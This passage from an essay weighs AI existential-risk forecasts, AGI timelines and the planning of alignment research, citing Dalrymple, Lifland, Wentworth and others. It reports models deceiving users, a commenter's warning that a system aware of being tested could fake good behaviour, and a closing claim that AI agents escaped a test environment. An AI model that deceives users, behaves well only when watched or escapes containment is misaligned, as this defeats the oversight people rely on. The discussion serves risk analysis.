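Suppose all 24 researchers had privately assumed the same 58.73% chance of an early solution, and the same 90% reduction in risk from it. Their estimate of the risk *without* a solution would then have been

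28.73% / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5873) ≈ 61%,

and the correct overall figure would still be 28.73%. If they had assumed only a 10% chance of an early solution, as Metaculus forecasters did that April, their risk without one would have been about 32%. Someone who believed the 59% estimate could then fairly lower the overall risk to about 15%. The size of the adjustment depends on how much more hopeful she is about alignment than the researchers were, and nobody had asked them.

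The mean combined answers to different questions. The post listed Steven Byrnes at 50%, but he explained that he had been discussing one kind of AGI, trained by having AI systems debate each other. He had claimed that any single training run would have more than a 50% chance of producing an AGI that wanted a catastrophe, though it might not succeed in causing one. He hadn't thought much about his overall P(doom), but guessed 90%.

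Rohin Shah made a similar complaint about his 30% estimate. It was for a very specific scenario in which developers build AGI with debate, and that scenario left out two major reasons for optimism. If he knew only that developers had used debate to build AGI, he said, his estimate might be closer to 10%. The 30% also covered only the risk from misalignment, not every way AI could cause a catastrophe.

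Apart Research accepted both corrections. Changing 50% to 90% and 30% to 10% would raise a mean of 24 estimates by less than one percentage point, because the two changes partly offset each other. But the post took its other numbers from similarly scattered sources, including a database of risk estimates and the reviewers of a report by Carlsmith, and some of those numbers were several years old.

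### If the order matters little

In January 2026, David Dalrymple estimated a 5–8% chance of human extinction, down from 40–50%. According to Transformer, the new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment. That makes it an estimate of *c*₂, the risk without an early solution. If he's right, a perfect solution tomorrow could lower the risk of extinction by at most eight percentage points, and forecasting whether alignment is solved before AGI arrives would help little in predicting whether people will survive.

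Dalrymple, who writes online as "davidad", explained the change in Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*. He thinks current AI systems are "in the right basin", meaning that their values are good enough that the systems will improve them through reflection and while helping to build their successors. He considers today's systems far from flawless, but thinks AI development will probably lead from them to systems that can end the danger in a way most people would accept. If he is right, alignment could arrive after AGI, because the AGI would do the remaining alignment work.

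Like Garriga-Alonso, he thinks language models learn human values from their training text, and he considers it crucial that this happens before anyone trains them to pursue goals. He contrasts them with AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself and became extremely capable without learning anything about right and wrong. AlphaZero's predecessor had shaken his optimism about AI, and he regained it only over the past year.

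Much of his evidence comes from long conversations with models. In a later interview, *Alignment with Awakening* on The Cognitive Revolution, he put his P(doom) below 5% but called this evidence "so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, that I can't even transfer the evidence". He suggests that people talk to the models themselves.

Gabriel Alfour argues against this in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, his January debate with Dalrymple. He finds that models give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on the prompt, and that people tend to get answers that match their own psychology. He also warns that talking to something for hours trains a person as well as informing them. Someone could become more confident after these conversations because the models had reflected that person's own ideas back.

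Alfour adds that models regularly lie to him. Dalrymple agrees that they often deceive users, but compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation and still makes mistakes in an exam. With practice, that student will improve faster than one who never understood. By this reasoning, his view could be right even if models behave badly, which also makes it hard to test. He says question-and-answer benchmarks can't measure the quality he has in mind, but people with more than a thousand hours' experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours.

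Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but argues that alignment isn't improving fast enough to match the higher stakes. For example, if each new generation were half as likely to fail badly but each failure did three times as much damage, the expected damage would grow by 50% each generation.

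Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if governments coordinated internationally and people invested heavily in safety. That figure is within the range Dalrymple expects with no further progress. The two therefore disagree a great deal about how much alignment research and political effort can achieve.

Even if Dalrymple is right about models, solving alignment first wouldn't remove all of his remaining risk. In the interview he lists five ways that AI could still lead to disaster:

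- he is wrong that AI systems tend towards wisdom;
- competition for land makes it too costly to keep human bodies alive, because solar panels are worth more than crops;
- someone uses AI to create a biological catastrophe;
- a country launches a first strike with an AI weapon that turns out not to be decisive;
- two powerful and violent coalitions go to war.

The last three could all happen with AI systems that faithfully serve the people who command them.

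Dalrymple's low figure also depends on what he counts as doom. He considers it "100% inevitable" that biological humans will gradually lose power to AI over about a century, and doesn't think this is necessarily bad. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* defines existential catastrophe to include a future in which humans lose the ability to make meaningful choices and control their own destiny. Someone who adopted this definition could accept all of Dalrymple's predictions and still expect a catastrophe.

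### Risk by the year AGI arrives

A forecaster can relate AGI timelines to risk without predicting when alignment will be solved. In September 2022, Lifland asked people for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, given that AGI arrived in each of five periods. About 40 people answered each question. The next table shows their median answers beside Lifland's own forecasts.

| AGI arrives | Chance of this (Lifland) | Risk if it does (Lifland) | Risk if it does (median answer) |
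|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 87% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 75% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 65% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 46% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 34% |

Multiplying Lifland's two columns and adding the results gives a total risk of 50.45%, which matches his separate guess of about 50%. The median answers, combined with his AGI dates, give 49%. The totals are similar, but the typical respondent's risk estimates depended much more on when AGI arrives than Lifland's did.

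Lifland explained his flatter numbers by dividing the good outcomes into three groups. He gave a 10% chance that alignment is fairly easy, in which case the date of AGI would hardly matter. He gave a 20% chance that hard technical work solves it, probably with help from weaker AIs but without much help from governments. Extra years would help most here, though they might not give researchers more time with the powerful systems they need to study. He gave another 20% to hard technical work combined with a coordinated slowdown. He was unsure whether a later AGI would help in that case, because the companies leading the race by then might care less about alignment.

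Newer AGI forecasts raise the total under this method. The October 2026 Metaculus forecast for the first general AI implies roughly a 42% chance of arrival before 2030. If the chance reaches 80% by 2040 and 90% by 2060, Lifland's 2022 risks give a total of 55.6%, and the median answers give 64%. The earlier AGI dates therefore add about 5 percentage points to Lifland's total and 15 to the median one. These are not current risk estimates, because people have learned a great deal about AI since 2022 and might now answer all five questions differently.

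For AGI in the 2030s, the answers also ranged widely, from 3% to 96%. Lifland's thread appeared on two forums and at least one person accidentally voted twice, but removing the obvious duplicates changes the medians by no more than about three points. One reader asked which definition of AGI to use. That choice matters more, because people who imagined a system that could barely do office work would expect less risk than those who imagined one that could outthink any government.

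The table also doesn't show what a delay would achieve. AGI might arrive after 2060 because governments had restricted it, or because today's methods had stopped improving and researchers had to invent others. These causes would affect the risk differently, so a treaty that postponed AGI by ten years wouldn't necessarily produce the risk that people expect if AGI arrives late because it was hard to build.

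### Choosing a deadline

Alignment researchers may need a target date even if they can't forecast when they will finish. A solution that arrives at the median forecast date for AGI has an even chance of being too late, so a cautious planner chooses an earlier date from her AGI forecast and works backwards from it.

If developers need 18 months to put a new alignment method into use, researchers have to find it by May 2029 for it to be in use by November 2030, the median date for AGI in the October 2026 Metaculus forecast. For it to be in use by March 2028, when the forecast chance of AGI reaches 25%, they had to find it by September 2026. If projects also tend to take twice as long as planned, researchers can meet even the later deadline only with work they expect to finish in about 15 months.

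How early the target should be depends on the cost of missing it. Suppose each year that a solution is early costs *e*, perhaps because researchers rushed or gave up better ideas, and each year that it is late costs *l*. The planner minimises her expected cost by choosing the date at which the probability that AGI has arrived equals

*e* / (*e* + *l*).

A planner should use the median date if being a year late is as bad as being a year early, the 10% date if it is nine times as bad, and the 1% date if it is 99 times as bad.

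Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, argues for using the 10% date as the deadline because the whole world is at stake. In January he estimated that this date was 2026 and concluded that governments urgently needed a global pause, because nobody was going to solve alignment that year. He applies the deadline to a treaty banning superintelligence, which avoids the problem that setting a very early target doesn't make research finish any sooner. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* reaches a milder version of the same conclusion. It doubts that researchers are on track to finish in time, expresses discomfort with letting AGI align itself unsupervised, and recommends expanding the field faster and buying time.

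If 2026 ends without AGI, Colbourn's estimate will not have been wrong, since events with a 10% chance usually don't happen. But his readers had other objections. One reader, fergusq, argued that the forecasts Colbourn relied on don't concern a dangerous system, because a company could fine-tune an existing language model to pass the tests in the weak-AGI question without making it good at anything else. Colbourn replied that a single system able to pass all the tests would have to be general, and that it could automate AI research and quickly lead to superintelligence. Fergusq pointed out that the rules don't forbid training a system specifically for those tests. Colbourn conceded this but observed that nobody seemed to be doing it.

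Fergusq recommended forecasting automated AI research directly, since that was what Colbourn feared. The AI Futures Project does roughly this with its milestones. Colbourn worried that by the time anyone could confirm that a system matched the best AI researchers, it might be too late to stop what followed.

Another reader, Marcus Abramovitch, didn't think the chance of AGI in 2026 or the chance of doom given AGI was above 10%. That implies at most a 1% risk of doom from an AGI built that year. He still considered AI risk one of the most important problems to work on, so a planner can take the problem seriously without accepting Colbourn's numbers.

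### Planning for futures with more time

There is also an argument for planning around *later* dates. If alignment usually succeeds because people coordinate to delay AGI, or use a limited AI to gain time, then AGI will tend to come late in the futures that go well. On this view, planners should give these futures more weight than an ordinary AGI forecast does.

Lifland's 2022 numbers show how large the effect might be. His median forecast for AGI is about 2050. Counting only the futures without a catastrophe would move it to about 2054, or to about 2060 with the median answers from his thread, where the risk falls faster over time. So the argument could justify a somewhat longer plan, but only for someone who already thinks the risk falls a lot with time.

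A planner should consider how much her work would improve a future as well as how likely that future is. If alignment is easy and everything goes well regardless, nobody's work changes the outcome, however likely that future is. A delay also has to start before AGI arrives, so someone who expects people to delay AGI may need to start campaigning for it now.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compares the value of working on three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each scenario, it multiplies how much someone could reduce takeover risk by how valuable the future would be if no takeover happens. Two of its authors separately guessed the second factor. One expects the future to be 29% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario, and the other expects it to be 54% more valuable. Both expect it to be less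 valuable in the 2045 scenario than in the 2035 scenario.

Forethought worries that a very fast transition would make it easier for a small group to seize power, and that a slow one would give authoritarian governments longer to catch up. If it's right, a researcher would have to cut takeover risk by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good as a one-point cut in the 2035 scenario. Forethought thinks people who already know the field well may be able to achieve the larger cut. It recommends that funders focus on the later end of a two-to-ten-year range, because starting organisations and training people takes time. These comparisons leave out how likely each scenario is, so a planner still has to weight them by her own AGI forecast.

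### Whether timelines should change the research

*AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (John Wentworth, 2022) argues that most of this planning has little effect on what alignment researchers should do. If AGI is more than about 18 months away, developers have time to implement a better idea than today's best, so researchers should look for one and improve their basic understanding. If AGI is more than about five years away, the field also has time to train talented newcomers. Beyond that, whether AGI takes ten years or a hundred makes little difference to these decisions, though it may matter enormously for survival.

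One reader objected that the date of the first AGI is closely connected to what kind of system it will be. If it arrives within ten years, it will probably resemble current language models, so studying their internal workings is worthwhile. If it takes thirty, engineers may have replaced those models, and much of that work might be useless. Wentworth agreed that the kind of system matters but thought researchers should forecast it directly. The reader's point still seems useful, because a reliable AGI date would be good evidence about the kind of system.

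Another reader argued that some ideas are worth developing only if there is time to finish them, and that if timelines are short, engineers should work on shortening the 18 months. Wentworth replied that he would care about timelines if there were a serious chance of AGI arriving before an idea could be put into use.

By his own rule, timelines matter now. In August 2022, most forecasters considered AGI within 18 months very unlikely. The October 2026 Metaculus forecast puts the chance of AGI within 18 months at about one in four. A researcher who trusts that forecast has to plan for the possibility of relying on today's methods, and a student who needs five years of training will more likely than not finish too late.

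*Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research*, the 2022 reply to Wentworth, estimated that AGI would arrive in about 15 years if AI didn't speed up its own development, and in about five if it did. It also gave roughly a 5% chance that, within five years, a system would start improving itself so quickly that people would lose control of it within a month or two. That system might come from a small group using an unusual design, such as one based on the parts of the human brain that produce intelligence but not compassion. Because of this, the reply placed less value on mentoring and on research that needs many years of uninterrupted thought.

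He wanted researchers to build a secure testing environment first. They would need one eventually, so building it early would waste little, and small groups could use it to check unfamiliar designs. Researchers could run a system slowly there, read its internal activity at every step, and erase its memory between tests. A commenter warned that if a system worked out that it was in a simulation, researchers would learn nothing from its good behaviour.

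The author was confident that this would be safe even for a mildly superintelligent system, as long as people used the environment only to study it. But OpenAI's agents broke out of a test before they attacked Hugging Face, so it is evidently hard to build an environment that is secure even against systems well short of superintelligence.
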